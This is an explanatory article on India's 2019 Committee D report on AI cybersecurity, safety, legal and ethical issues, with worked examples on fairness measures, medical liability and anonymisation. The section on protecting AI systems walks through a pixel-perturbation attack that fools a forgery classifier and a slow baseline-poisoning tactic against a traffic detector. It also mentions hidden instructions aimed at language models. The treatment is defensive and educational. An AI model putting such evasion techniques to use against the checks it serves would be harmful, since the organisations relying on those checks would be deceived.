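# India's Committee D Report on AI Cybersecurity, Safety, Law and Ethics (2019)

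## What was Committee D, and why was it set up?

Committee D was one of four expert committees that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) formed in February 2018 to help it prepare a national policy on artificial intelligence. It covered cybersecurity, safety, and the legal and ethical issues that AI raises. Rajat Moona, then Director of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bhilai, chaired the committee. Its 55-page report came out in July 2019, alongside the other three committees' reports. The report advised the ministry and was not binding. At the time, India had no law on AI and no general data protection statute, and its internet law dated from 2000.

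MeitY is the central government's department for electronics, software and the internet. It administers India's internet law and runs Digital India, the programme that moves public services online. When it released the four reports, it explained its interest in AI in a short notice, which SCC Online reproduced. The ministry expected AI to change how people live and work, saw other countries adopting it, and wanted a policy framework because AI could affect the economy and society. Digital India's web page *Artificial Intelligence Committees Reports* has nearly the same wording. These reasons are very general, and MeitY mentioned no accident, crime or court case. It seems to have been preparing for a technology it wanted more than reacting to any particular harm.

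### From the 2017 Task Force to the four reports

The Ministry of Commerce and Industry took up AI before MeitY did. It set up an AI Task Force on 24 August 2017, headed by V. Kamakoti, a professor at IIT Madras. ICRIER, an economic research institute in New Delhi, dates the start of Indian policy discussion on AI to that day. The commerce ministry wanted a policy and legal framework for deploying AI, with recommendations for government, industry and researchers. The Task Force reported in January 2018. According to OpenGov Asia, one of its main proposals was an inter-ministerial national mission to coordinate AI work across the country.

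The Task Force focused mostly on where AI would be useful. *India Takes the First Step to Building an AI Vision* (Reddy, 2018) described its report as an effort to find where AI could most benefit the Indian state, economy and citizens, and counted ten domains that it picked out. The Task Force gave less attention to security and law. *The AI Task Force Report*, a critique from the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, objected that the Task Force had tied transparency and accountability only to data breaches, and had raised them only for the retail sector. The critique also called for it to consider security by design, in which engineers build protection into a product from the start, and argued that its treatment of national security covered cost and capacity but left out ethical and legal questions. MeitY assigned most of these topics to Committee D, although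 its notice does not link the committee's remit to these criticisms.

Vandana's *IT Ministry constitutes committees on artificial intelligence* reports that MeitY held a day-long workshop on AI for good governance in January 2018, with people from the IITs and from Nasscom, the software industry's trade body. Within a few weeks, Finance Minister Arun Jaitley announced in his Budget speech that NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, would start a national programme on AI. The same Budget doubled the money for Digital India to over 3,073 crore (about 30.7 billion) rupees.

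On 8 February the Committee of Secretaries, made up of the top civil servants of the central ministries, assigned NITI Aayog to write a national AI strategy. SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018) gives the date. The next day a senior official told the Press Trust of India that MeitY had formed its four committees. Business Standard ran the story as *IT Min forms 4 groups to deliberate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The Ministry of Defence already had its own task force, so at least four arms of the central government were working on AI policy at about the same time.

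NITI Aayog finished well ahead of the committees. It put its discussion paper, the National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence, on its website on 4 June 2018. The paper concentrated on five sectors:

- healthcare
- agriculture
- education
- smart cities and infrastructure
- smart mobility and transportation

NITI Aayog's paper also covered some of Committee D's subjects. ICRIER notes its emphasis on "Responsible AI" and its specific recommendations on ethics, privacy and security. NITI Aayog later described the paper as advocating responsible use of AI to address ethical concerns. Officials who read Committee D's report in July 2019 therefore already had a year-old paper on some of the same questions, from a body with a broader mandate.

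### How MeitY divided the work

The four committees had the same terms of reference. The fullest account of them is in Koshy, in *India's Comprehensive Plan for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Development and Governance*, a web post that needs some care because it runs the 2018 committees together with a separate consultation of January 2025. Koshy gives six tasks:

- identify the key areas for applying AI and recommend how to speed up its adoption there
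- find government systems where AI could lower costs and improve services
- propose a technical framework or platform for AI, including the supply of data
- recommend policy on the legal framework, data privacy and cybersecurity
- suggest how to handle concerns about employment, skills and retraining
- recommend a framework for research and for new Centres of Excellence

The list closely matches the four committees' subjects, which suggests Koshy is right. Only the fourth task clearly belongs to Committee D. The words "ethics" and "safety" are in the committee's official name but don't appear in any of the six tasks.

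The official who spoke to the press in February 2018 described the fourth committee's field as "legal, regulatory, ethical and cyber security issues", according to the fuller text of the agency story carried by Zee Business. In late July, C. R. Chaudhary, a junior commerce minister, listed it as the "Committee on cybersecurity, safety, legal and ethical issues" in a written reply to the upper house of Parliament, which TaxTMI reproduced. The change from "regulatory" to "safety" may not mean much, since the February wording was an official's loose description, but the final title does cover more than the one line in the terms of reference.

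Committee A dealt with platforms and data. According to Chronicle India's *Committee on Platforms and Data for AI*, its central idea was a National Artificial Intelligence Resource Platform, a shared hub where researchers could find data, tools and literature described to a common standard. Committee B was to choose national missions. Chronicle India's *Committee on Leveraging AI for identifying National Missions in Key Sectors* lists candidate sectors from agriculture and water to law and finance, with technical contests and "grand challenges" to attract participants. Committee C covered technological capabilities, skills, retraining and research.

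Committee C's report, MeitY's *Report of Committee* (2019), has a short chapter on how its recommendations depended on the other three reports. The committee left the availability of data and the protection of individual rights to Committee A, and the choice of missions to Committee B. It wrote that the use of data and the possible biases of algorithms required ethical norms and care over security and legal issues, and it presumed that Committee D would cover these fully. It was sure that MeitY would resolve any overlaps or disagreements between the reports.

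There was plenty of overlap to sort out, because Committee C also made recommendations on law and ethics. In its chapter on policy and regulation, it recommended privacy laws modelled on the Fair Information Practice Principles, which it attributed to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It wanted organisations that use AI to be able to show regulators that they had proper processes in place, under a five-part scheme from the Information Accountability Foundation. It also asked governments to decide which uses of AI need an explainable algorithm.

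Committee C proposed that India deal with technology and data issues in the short term, ethical issues in the medium term, and social and legal issues only in the long term. It warned that regulating too early could stifle the industry. Yet MeitY had asked Committee D to work on the legal and ethical questions at the same time. If the ministry had followed Committee C's order, much of Committee D's work would have had to wait. MeitY released the four reports separately and did not specify in its notice which should prevail where they differ.

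### Members and method

According to Mohan's newspaper article in *The Tribune*, *Securing AI is as relevant as its use for cyber security*, Professor Rajat Moona of IIT Bhilai chaired Committee D, which had eleven members. Mohan does not name the others, so we cannot tell from the article exactly how many academics, companies and officials were on the committee.

What can be said about interests is looser. The official who announced the committees told the press that, taken together, they included IIT directors, Nasscom officials, private-sector representatives and eminent researchers. Moona fits the first of these. Committee C's published roster gives an idea of what such a mix looked like in practice:

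| Background | People on Committee C's roster |
|---|---|
| Chair | R. Chandrashekhar, a former MeitY secretary who had been president of Nasscom until March 2018 |
| Industry | Two Nasscom officers, one person from Nvidia and one from Intel |
| Universities | The directors of IIT Hyderabad and IIIT Delhi, and Kamakoti of IIT Madras |
| Government | A director of C-DAC, the state's advanced computing centre, and a MeitY official as convenor |

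Kamakoti's presence gave the Commerce Ministry's Task Force a direct personal link to MeitY's exercise. Nobody on Committee C's roster has a legal, consumer or civil-liberties affiliation, which is not very surprising for a committee on skills and research. The same gap would matter much more on Committee D, whose subjects included liability and privacy, but Committee C's roster doesn't prove whether Committee D had it. The official's description in February 2018 did not mention lawyers or civil-society groups for any of the four committees.

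Chronicle India's *Committee on Cyber Security, Safety, Legal and Ethical Issues*, a summary of the report for general readers, lists its main recommendations under short headings such as technology development, cybersecurity challenges and anonymisation infrastructure. It describes the committee's task as studying the link between AI and cybersecurity, which is narrower than the official title. Mohan also writes almost entirely about cybersecurity. This focus may reflect the two summarisers' interests as much as the balance of the 55-page report.

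At least on cybersecurity, the committee worked by informed extrapolation. Its members thought it nearly impossible to predict what AI would be able to do, so they looked at what human attackers and defenders were already doing and imagined machines doing the same things at computer speed and on a far larger scale. This is a reasonable approach to a fast-moving technology and needs no special data, but the resulting forecasts rest on the members' judgement. Mohan's article contains no survey, experiment or cost estimate from the committee to support them.

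### The report's status and the question of public comment

Committee D's recommendations could bind a company or public body only if Parliament passed a statute or a ministry issued rules under an existing one. MeitY did not present the committees' reports as government policy. It wrote only that the committees had submitted them, that they were in the public domain, and that the policy framework was still to come. In November 2025, MeitY published a national framework, the AI Governance Guidelines, which are also non-binding.

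It is less clear whether the ministry asked for public comment. Koshy writes that citizens could send feedback on the reports for the committees or MeitY to consider, but the release notice, as SCC Online printed it, contains no such invitation. The only closing date in Koshy's post, 27 January 2025, is for the later consultation on a different document. Koshy doesn't say how many responses the 2019 reports received or what MeitY did with them, so there is no good basis for saying that public comment changed anything.

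### Indian law as the committee found it

The main statute needed to understand the committee's legal recommendations is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), which governs electronic records, online offences and online platforms. Under Section 79, known as the safe harbour, an intermediary such as a social network, web host or online marketplace is generally not liable for what other people post or send through it. Outlook Business' *What Is Safe Harbour and Why Is India Rethinking It* explains that without this protection, a platform could face legal action over millions of posts, images and videos every day.

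A platform can lose the safe harbour if it does not exercise due diligence. In a reply in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house, the government explained that this applies to the rules it issued in February 2021, which include a duty to act quickly against prohibited misinformation and deepfakes. Those rules came after Committee D's report, but the Act already made immunity conditional on diligence. AI complicates this because, as Outlook Business points out, an AI system may generate content rather than only host what a user has supplied. That makes it much harder for a platform to treat the output as somebody else's.

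Privacy law rested mainly on the Constitution, and there was little detailed legislation. On 24 August 2017, the same day that the Commerce Ministry set up its Task Force, nine judges of the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* that privacy is a fundamental right under the Constitution. The government can intrude on that right only if it has a law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. NeGD, the government's National e-Governance Division, still treats the judgment as one of the safeguards around the IT Act.

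A right against the state does not govern how a hospital or lender uses records to train a model. That requires a statute, and in July 2019 India had only a draft. MeitY had appointed a committee of experts under Justice B. N. Srikrishna on 31 July 2017 to work on data protection, and the committee delivered its report, *A Free and Fair Digital Economy*, with a bill attached on 27 July 2018. The government introduced a different version, the Personal Data Protection Bill, in the lower house on 11 December 2019, about five months after Committee D's report came out. Committee D was therefore advising on AI and personal data before the general rules on personal data were settled.

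## What did the report recommend on cybersecurity, safety and standards?

Committee D mostly recommended security measures the government could take without waiting for Parliament, such as supporting research, holding competitions and writing better purchasing contracts. Chronicle India summarizes each recommendation in a sentence or two and leaves out most of the committee's reasoning.

The committee asked for more work on tools that use AI to defend computer systems of any kind. It also addressed the separate problem of protecting AI systems themselves from attack, and asked for research to identify new types of vulnerability in AI applications.

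### Using AI to defend computer systems

Suppose a computer in a district office normally sends about 200 megabytes of data a day, nearly all of it during working hours and to the same few government servers. One night at 3 a.m., it sends 40 gigabytes to an address it has never contacted. A tool that detects only known malicious software could miss this, because the intruder may not have used any. A detection system trained on the office's past traffic is more likely to catch it. The system scores each new connection by how much its volume, timing and destination differ from the usual, and alerts a person when the score passes a set limit.

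Setting that limit is difficult. A network might carry a million connections a day, ten of which belong to an attack. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless connection in a thousand would still produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real, and staff may soon stop reading the alerts. A stricter limit cuts false alarms but lets more attacks through. Funders of such tools therefore need to measure both kinds of error on realistic traffic.

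Realistic network traffic is hard to get for developers who don't run a network. India's telecom regulator, TRAI (2022), later pointed out that network operators can test AI products on their own live networks, while other developers may lack access to one and build a worse product as a result. It discussed a regulatory sandbox, where developers can try out a system in a controlled setting for a limited time before it goes live. TRAI was writing about telecom products in general, but a start-up building an intrusion detector would face the same problem.

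### Protecting AI systems from attack

For example, a system might check photographs of identity cards for forgeries. Each photograph has 10,000 pixels. The system multiplies each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and rejects the card if the total is above zero. A forged card scores 0.6, so the system rejects it.

An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel's brightness by 0.01, lowering it where the weight is positive and raising it where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1. The forged card now scores −0.4 and the system accepts it, although a person would probably see no difference between the two pictures. Real classifiers are more complicated, but attackers can fool many of them in much the same way, by making many small changes that all push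 the score in one direction.

A programmer can often fix an ordinary software bug by correcting a few lines of code, but this flaw is in the system's weights, and the code does exactly what its developer intended. Training the system on altered pictures helps mainly against the kinds of alteration its developers thought of, so it makes sense to fund research into vulnerabilities as well as repairs. The committee's broad wording, which covers research on "new types" of vulnerability, also remains useful because it includes hidden instructions in the text that a language model reads, a problem few people were worrying about in 2019.

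An agency that buys AI to defend its network must also protect that AI from attack. For example, if a detector keeps updating its baseline for normal traffic, an intruder can send slightly more data each night until a very large transfer looks routine.

Another government task force divided the field in the same way. K. VijayRaghavan, then the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, started it to work on cybersecurity and AI. According to *Advisory Activities*, a web page from CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, the task force aimed to achieve self-reliance in security tools that use AI and to build secure AI systems.

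### Competitions and shared practice

The committee proposed AI-based cybersecurity challenges to find people who could do this work. It expected the contests to produce new ideas, and the winners would get further support to develop their technology. Contests make sense when officials don't know who the best teams are, because a group of students with no record of government work can demonstrate a detector more easily than it can persuade a ministry to fund a proposal.

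The organisers of a good contest need to give every team the same data. They also need to hold back some types of attack for the final round, or the teams will build detectors that recognise only the practice attacks. They could let teams try to fool each other's detectors too, which would test both halves of the security problem at once.

Chronicle India does not specify how much support the winners would get, or for how long. That support matters because a winning prototype still needs a lot of work before an agency can rely on it. Committee C's report, which MeitY published alongside Committee D's, made a similar point about AI in general. It said developers had already shown that many uses were feasible in controlled conditions, and the task was to make them work in the field.

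The advice on sharing best practice is less detailed. The committee wanted steps to encourage it "through various means", and Chronicle India names only one, government purchasing. A bank that discovers people fooling its face-matching system with printed photographs could usefully warn other banks, but it also has reasons to keep quiet, since a warning would reveal its own weakness and may bring questions from its regulator. CERT-In, a national agency that already collected reports of cybersecurity incidents, would have been an obvious place to send such warnings, but it is not in Chronicle India's list.

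### What "safety" covered

Writers on AI use "safety" in several senses. It can mean that a robot or vehicle does not injure anyone, that a system works reliably outside the laboratory, or that an operator can follow what a machine is doing and take over in time. Some use it to mean that people keep control of AI systems much more capable than today's.

Chronicle India uses the word "safety" only in the committee's name. None of the recommendations it lists deals with physical injury, how operators and machines work together, or losing control of advanced AI. They address reliability only indirectly, since research on vulnerabilities would cover failures caused by an attacker but not those caused by fog or an unfamiliar accent. Committee C came closer to that subject when it observed that speech recognition works well in a laboratory but much less well with India's many dialects, or when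 someone calls from a mobile phone in a public place.

The list also contains no safety limits, such as a maximum speed for delivery robots near pedestrians, and no design duties, such as a requirement for a stop button or for a doctor to approve each prescription.

The summary is so short that it could have left out a whole chapter of the 55-page report, so its omission of these subjects is weak evidence that the committee ignored them. But early accounts of the committee's job, in the terms of reference that Koshy gives and in Digital Watch's *Indian government creates committees on AI*, don't mention safety, so it was probably a minor subject next to security. Indian policy still uses the word loosely. In MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which include an AI Safety Institute, the ministry's secretary wrote that the framework should support "evolving conceptions of safety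 and trust".

### Standards, testing and certification

The committee came closest to proposing technical standards when it suggested that an independent organisation could create resources for testing and certifying AI systems for ethical features such as fairness and transparency. These would presumably include test data, measuring software and written procedures precise enough for two laboratories to get the same result.

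Chronicle India's summary does not specify whether the new organisation would run the tests and issue certificates as well as create the resources. There is a case for separating these jobs, because an organisation that earns its income from the firms it certifies has a reason to write an easy test. The summary also does not specify whether certification would be compulsory. If it were voluntary, it would matter mainly to firms whose customers asked for a certificate.

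Chronicle India names no standards body, although India already had one working on AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2025) dates its committee on AI and big data, LITD 30, to 2018. A membership list from that November includes Intel, the Indian space agency, several IITs and MeitY (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2018). MeitY, the ministry that received Committee D's advice, therefore already had a seat on a committee that could have written the technical standards.

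Agreed fairness tests took much longer to develop. In August 2024 the Bureau of Indian Standards was still collecting Indian comments on a draft international text about unwanted bias in classification. An organisation that started testing in 2019 would probably have had to write many of its own fairness tests.

### Why a certifier must choose a measure of fairness

In a hypothetical example that is not from Committee D's report, a bank's AI system receives 300 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B. It approves 180 (60%) from group A and 126 (42%) from group B.

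A certifier could begin by comparing the approval rates, which have a ratio of 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign in hiring, and a certifier that applied the same rule would fail the bank.

Now suppose the certifier also knows which applicants would repay a loan:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 200 | 110 |
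| Approved among them | 160 (80%) | 88 (80%) |
| Applicants who would default | 100 | 190 |
| Approved among them | 20 (20%) | 38 (20%) |
| All approvals | 180 (60%) | 126 (42%) |

A second measure of fairness compares how often the system approves people in each group, counting only those who would repay. The rate is 80% in both groups, so the ratio is 1.00 and the bank passes. The system also treats future defaulters in the two groups alike.

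The verdicts differ because two-thirds of group A would repay, against about 37% of group B. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of repayers whom the system approves, and *f* the share of defaulters whom it approves. The group's approval rate is then:

*f* + *p*(*t* − *f*)

With *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, this gives 0.60 for group A and 0.42 for group B. If *p* differs between the groups, a system with the same *t* and *f* for both must approve them at different rates unless *t* equals *f*. In that case, it approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers, so it is no use to a bank.

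The bank could raise group B's approval rate to 60% by approving 54 more people, but only 22 of the group's rejected applicants would repay. Even if the bank found all 22, the other 32 people it approved would default. It would also be approving every applicant in group B who would repay, compared with 80% of those in group A.

More testing cannot settle which measure is right. People who think group B repays less often because of past discrimination in jobs and wages may prefer to compare approval rates, while those who mainly want equally reliable borrowers to have equal chances will prefer the second measure. The certifier has to choose a measure before testing and state it on the certificate. Otherwise, each bank will pick the measure that makes it look best.

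Both measures also need data that may be missing. A lender may not record which group an applicant belongs to, and it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so the certifier would have to estimate their repayment.

There is no obvious ratio for measuring transparency, so a certifier would more likely check whether the developer has documented the training data and known error rates.

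### Government purchasing

The committee also wanted the government to use its purchasing contracts to promote good practice on security, privacy and other issues, and thought this could move the market towards more responsible use of AI. For example, a public hospital that buys software to read X-rays can require an independent security test before delivery, repair of serious flaws within 30 days, and access to the system's records. The hospital can withhold payment if the supplier doesn't meet these terms, and none of this needs a new law. A supplier that also sells to private hospitals probably won't want to maintain two versions of its product, so private patients may benefit too.

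Purchasing and certification would help each other, because a certificate gives officials something definite to ask for and government orders give firms a reason to get certified. But until someone has chosen the measures, officials can only ask for a "fair" system, which any bidder can promise. NITI Aayog later addressed this gap by proposing that an oversight body work with sector regulators to identify design standards and acceptable benchmarks for priority uses, which the government could then make mandatory for public purchases. It also wanted model tender documents for AI. According to NeGD, Tamil Nadu's 2024 policy on safe and ethical AI similarly combines a scoring scheme for AI systems with purchasing guidance and a monitoring committee.

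The government's influence as a buyer is limited to the contracts it signs. It does not extend to a private lender that buys scoring software from a private firm, or to an employer that builds its own hiring tool. A purchasing rule also doesn't cover systems a public agency develops in-house, unless the agency applies the same conditions to itself. Officials need enough skill to check what a supplier delivers, and the conditions may cost small firms more than they can afford. A patient harmed by the X-ray software is not a party to the hospital's contract and generally cannot enforce it.

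### Who was to do the work

None of the recommendations in Chronicle India's list includes a budget or deadline or names an agency. The purchasing advice is for the government as a whole, the certification proposal calls for an independent organisation without identifying one, and the rest don't specify who should act.

The summary may have left out such details, but other committees gave them more attention. Committee C promised action plans and targets for each major part of its report, and proposed a national council with its own secretariat. SETS's *Task Force Report for CybSec4AI*, from the Principal Scientific Adviser's task force, has a chapter on its timetable and budget, and recommends a national test bed and a repository of datasets. To start Committee D's competitions in August 2019, a MeitY official would first have had to find an organiser, money and realistic network data.

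## What did the report recommend on liability, privacy and ethics?

Committee D wanted the government to build a way to anonymise large datasets and to encourage public agencies to share their data with developers. It also wanted people to know enough about AI systems to ask for an explanation when a decision harms them. Chronicle India's summary adds certification for fairness and using government purchasing contracts to promote good privacy practices.

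Chronicle India's summary of the report's key recommendations includes none on liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm. It does not mention whether the committee thought existing law was good enough, name a statute for Parliament to review, or divide responsibility between the firms that develop AI systems, the organisations that deploy them and the people who use them. It also has no proposal to make AI systems legal persons or to insure against the damage they cause. The full report may well discuss some of this, since the committee's title included legal issues.

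Other governments had already identified liability as a problem. The Centre for Internet & Society found that it was among the regulatory questions raised across national AI strategies, along with explainability, bias and privacy.

### A missed tumour under the law of 2019

In this invented case, a woman pays a private hospital for a CT scan of her chest. The hospital's diagnostic software marks the scan as normal, and a radiologist with 80 scans to read that day signs the report after a quick look. Eleven months later, another hospital finds a lung tumour that is visible on the old scan and has now spread.

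*Doctor, Bot, or Both*, an editorial on medical AI in India, notes that the country has no specific law for such cases, so she has to rely on general law. The most important new statute was the Consumer Protection Act, 2019, which Parliament passed in August 2019, a few weeks after Committee D's report came out. Its chapter on product liability took effect in July 2020. The 1986 law it replaced had no such chapter. The rest of the example assumes the new Act is in force.

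To win a negligence claim against a doctor, a patient must prove four things, which Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka list in *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime*: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, actual harm, and that the breach caused the harm. The duty is easy to show, because a radiologist owes one to every patient whose scan they read. Breach is harder to show. Since *Jacob Mathew v. State of Punjab* (2005), Indian courts have compared the doctor with an ordinary competent practitioner in the same field, so a radiologist who misses a small tumour is not negligent if most radiologists would have missed it too. The patient has a better case if the radiologist simply trusted the AI software, but in 2019 the profession had little settled practice on how far to rely on it.

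Causation may be the hardest part. Suppose prompt treatment saves 50 of every 100 patients with this tumour, and late treatment saves 30. Of the 70 who die after a late diagnosis, 50 would have died even with prompt treatment. If the woman dies and her family sues, they can show only that the delay causes 20 in 70 such deaths, or about 29%. A court that requires proof that the delay more likely than not caused her death would reject their claim. It would be easier to prove that she went through harsher treatment because of the delay.

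The hospital is liable for its radiologist's negligence. The patient can also blame it for its own choices, such as using the software without first testing it on its own patients. The Supreme Court held in *Indian Medical Association v. V. P. Shantha* (1995) that paid medical care is a service under consumer law, so the patient can complain to a consumer commission, which is usually cheaper than a civil suit. In *India*, a lawyers' guide to the country's AI law, Vellakkat, Sahay and colleagues (2024) cite section 35 of the Consumer Protection Act 2019 as the route for complaints about defective AI systems.

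Patients at government hospitals that treat everyone for free generally cannot use this route and have to go to an ordinary civil court. Committee D's advice on government purchasing would apply to these hospitals, so their patients might get better software but would have a harder time suing when it failed.

Section 83 of the Act allows a product liability action against a manufacturer, seller or service provider. Under section 84, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design, failure to meet an express warranty, or inadequate instructions and warnings, among other grounds. But the software's developer could object that the hospital was its customer and that the patient was never a consumer of the software.

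It could also object that the software is not a product. The Act defines a product as an article, goods or a substance in a gaseous, liquid or solid state. Software built into a scanner probably qualifies, but it is much less certain that a program the hospital uses over the internet does. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018), product legislation in civil law covers an AI program that counts as a product, but the claimant has to prove negligence if the program is a service. Menon and colleagues see the definitions of both "product" and "defect" as gaps in Indian law.

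Every detector misses some tumours, so a single miss does not prove a defect. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, which deals with British law, offers the patient a better argument, which is that a system is arguably defective if it makes systematic errors, such as misreading the scans of one identifiable type of patient more often. Suppose the software finds 94% of tumours overall but only 70% in people whose lungs have scars from tuberculosis, and the woman had that disease as a child. This pattern would be good evidence of a defective design. But the figures are probably on the developer's servers, and the developer may have updated the software since her scan.

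The developer may also have printed the 70% figure in its manual. Under section 87, a manufacturer can defeat a claim about missing warnings if only experts may legally use the product and the manufacturer took reasonable steps to warn them. The patient would then go back to the hospital and ask why it used the software on her despite the warning.

Vellakkat and colleagues write that developers are generally considered primarily liable for harm from AI, and users only in rare instances. For this patient, though, the hospital, as the user, would probably be primarily liable. It took her money, employs the radiologist and holds her records, and her claim against it does not depend on whether software counts as a product.

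Even a patient with good evidence needs a tribunal that can understand it. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026), a working paper from CeRAI at IIT Madras, still describes technical capacity as a problem for consumer forums and recommends that India's AI Safety Institute help them build it.

Committee D's recommendations would have helped the patient mainly by giving her evidence. Before the hospital bought the software, a tester might have found that it performed poorly on scarred lungs. She could have learned from an explanation that software had cleared her scan, which she might otherwise never have known. But she would still have had to prove the same things against the same defendants.

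In its report for MeitY, Committee C asked for clearer liability rules for AI in healthcare and safe harbours for intermediaries. It wanted the division of responsibilities to follow the IT Act's limits on intermediary liability. That model suits a firm that only stores or transmits the scan, but it is a poor fit for the developer, whose diagnostic software produced the "normal" result. A safe harbour that covered the developer would end the patient's claim against it.

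### Legal personality, insurance and no-fault compensation

The following ideas were the main alternatives to ordinary liability law when Committee D was working, but Chronicle India does not attribute any of them to the committee.

One option was to make the AI system a legal person. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) argued that AI could not have constitutional rights but could have some property rights, which would guarantee that it could pay for damage it caused. This would help the patient because she would have one defendant and would not have to work out how far the developer, the hospital and the radiologist were each at fault.

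Indian law does not treat AI systems as legal persons. Vellakkat and colleagues attribute this to AI's lack of autonomy, since it depends on what people program into it. That isn't a very strong reason, because Indian courts already recognise companies and Hindu deities as legal persons. A better, practical objection is that a company has assets and people who answer for it, while diagnostic software has only the money someone sets aside for it. A developer could set aside very little and leave patients with a worthless claim. The law could require a minimum sum or insurance, but then the insurance, rather than legal personhood, would protect the patient, and a legislature can require insurance without making software a person.

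The same 2018 paper describes a European Parliament draft of May 2016 that proposed compulsory insurance for robots, as for cars, and a fund to protect people against robot accidents. The cost of insurance could be modest. If a hospital group reads 200,000 scans a year and pays four claims of 2.5 million rupees each, the claims come to 50 rupees a scan, before the insurer's own expenses. In 2019, however, insurers would have struggled to estimate the number of claims because they had so little experience of medical AI. An insurer that charges good and bad developers the same premium also gives them little reason to improve.

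Ordinary liability insurance pays only when someone is liable, so the patient would still need to prove her case. A no-fault scheme removes part of that burden. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* favours one for medical AI, and India already had a no-fault rule for road accidents. Under section 140 of the Motor Vehicles Act, 1988, which Vellakkat and colleagues cite, vehicle owners had to compensate for death or permanent disablement even if they were not at fault. The fixed sums were small, at 50,000 rupees for a death. A medical scheme would need to pay far more to be useful, and someone would still have to decide whether the missed tumour or the cancer itself caused the harm. Patients might also receive compensation without anyone finding out what went wrong with the software.

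### Anonymised data from public agencies

Developers need many scans and records to build better diagnostic software, and public hospitals hold large numbers of both. Committee D wanted "anonymization infrastructure" so that the government could open large datasets to developers. Chronicle India doesn't describe this infrastructure further, but it would presumably include shared software and trained staff, so that a district hospital with no privacy expert could send in its records and get back a version that is safe to release.

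Removing names is not enough. These six invented hospital records have no names, but the first column still gives each patient's PIN code (India's six-digit postcode), birth date and sex:

| Original record | After grouping | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 492001, 14 March 1961, female | 492, 1960s, female | Diabetes |
| 492001, 2 September 1964, female | 492, 1960s, female | Breast cancer |
| 492004, 21 June 1968, female | 492, 1960s, female | Asthma |
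| 492006, 9 November 1983, male | 492, 1980s, male | Tuberculosis |
| 492001, 17 May 1986, male | 492, 1980s, male | Hypertension |
| 492007, 30 January 1989, male | 492, 1980s, male | Depression |

An employer knows from its staff files that one of its managers is a woman born on 2 September 1964 who lives in PIN code 492001. It also knows that she went to this hospital. Only the second record matches these details, so the employer learns that she has had breast cancer.

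Such matches are common even in a complete dataset. Over 80 years there are about 29,200 possible birth dates, or *c* = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. If *n* people live in a PIN code and their birth dates are spread evenly, the chance that a given person shares their combination with nobody else there is about:

*e*^(−*n*/*c*)

India has roughly 19,000 PIN codes, with an average of about 70,000 people in each. If birth dates were spread evenly, about 30% of the people in an average PIN code would be the only person there with their sex and date of birth. In a rural PIN code with 10,000 people, about 84% would be. Real birth dates are not spread evenly, and older people are easier to single out because there are fewer of them.

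The second column lowers the risk by keeping only the first three digits of the PIN code and the decade of birth. Three records now match the manager, and the employer can't tell which is hers. Computer scientists call this *k*-anonymity, where each record matches at least *k* − 1 others on the grouped details (here *k* is 3). It doesn't always protect people. If all three women had breast cancer, the employer would still learn the manager's diagnosis.

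Grouping also makes the data less accurate. A developer who wants to know how cancer risk changes with age has to treat all three women as born around 1965, which may be wrong by about five years. If a factory in 492001 is making people ill, the extra cases may be hidden among cases from all the other PIN codes starting with 492. Larger groups are safer but make both problems worse. The method also works much better for tables than for doctors' notes, where a name or village can appear anywhere in the text.

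Anonymisation protects privacy only if it is good enough, so Committee C was too confident when it wrote that anonymisation "enables sensitive data to be shared without violating privacy". It also proposed a useful alternative, federated access, where the data stays with each hospital and developers run their analysis there. The hospitals can stop the analysis if something goes wrong, whereas nobody can recall a dataset once people have downloaded it. The drawbacks are that developers cannot look at the records freely, and each hospital needs computers and staff to run the developers' programs.

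Committee D wanted public agencies "sensitized and encouraged" to share data, which is weaker than a duty to share. Officials have good reason to hesitate, because whoever releases a hospital's records gets little credit if a start-up builds a useful product from them, but most of the blame if a journalist finds a minister's diagnosis in them. Encouragement would probably have changed little without clear rules on what an agency could safely release.

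### The data protection bill then in draft

India did not have those rules in July 2019. *Artificial intelligence in neurology, ethics, recent guideline, and law* notes that the IT Act was the country's only data protection law until 2023, and that it made companies handling data liable for compensation. The provision covered only companies and other commercial bodies, so patients could not use it to claim compensation from a government hospital that published identifiable records, though they could still rely on their constitutional right to privacy.

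The Srikrishna Committee's draft bill of July 2018 would have applied to public agencies too, with exceptions. It defined anonymisation as an irreversible process that met standards set by a new data protection authority, and it exempted anonymised data from the law. An agency could have shared patient records that met the standard without asking patients, but it would have needed a legal ground to share any other records, because they would still have been personal data.

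The bill therefore made Committee D's infrastructure more useful but also held it to a demanding standard. Grouping values makes people harder to identify, but it is hard to guarantee that nobody will ever be identified, especially as new datasets appear that can be matched against the old ones. The bill also made it a crime to re-identify people from de-identified data without their consent, punishable by up to three years in prison. That might have deterred the employer in the example if it had expected to be caught.

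Committee C wanted robust privacy law but recommended that India, as a matter of principle, not restrict data sharing unless national security left no other way. It wanted patients to be able to demand that one healthcare provider pass their records to another, with a penalty for refusing. It was willing to regulate the use of data but advised against any other new controls on the use of AI at that stage.

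### Public awareness and explanations

The last recommendation in Chronicle India's list is headed "Public Empowerment". The committee wanted to raise awareness of ethical issues and share information on how AI systems work, so that people "can seek explanation" when a decision adversely affects them. This is an aim rather than a legal right. Chronicle India's wording gives nobody a duty to answer and includes no deadline, regulator or appeal.

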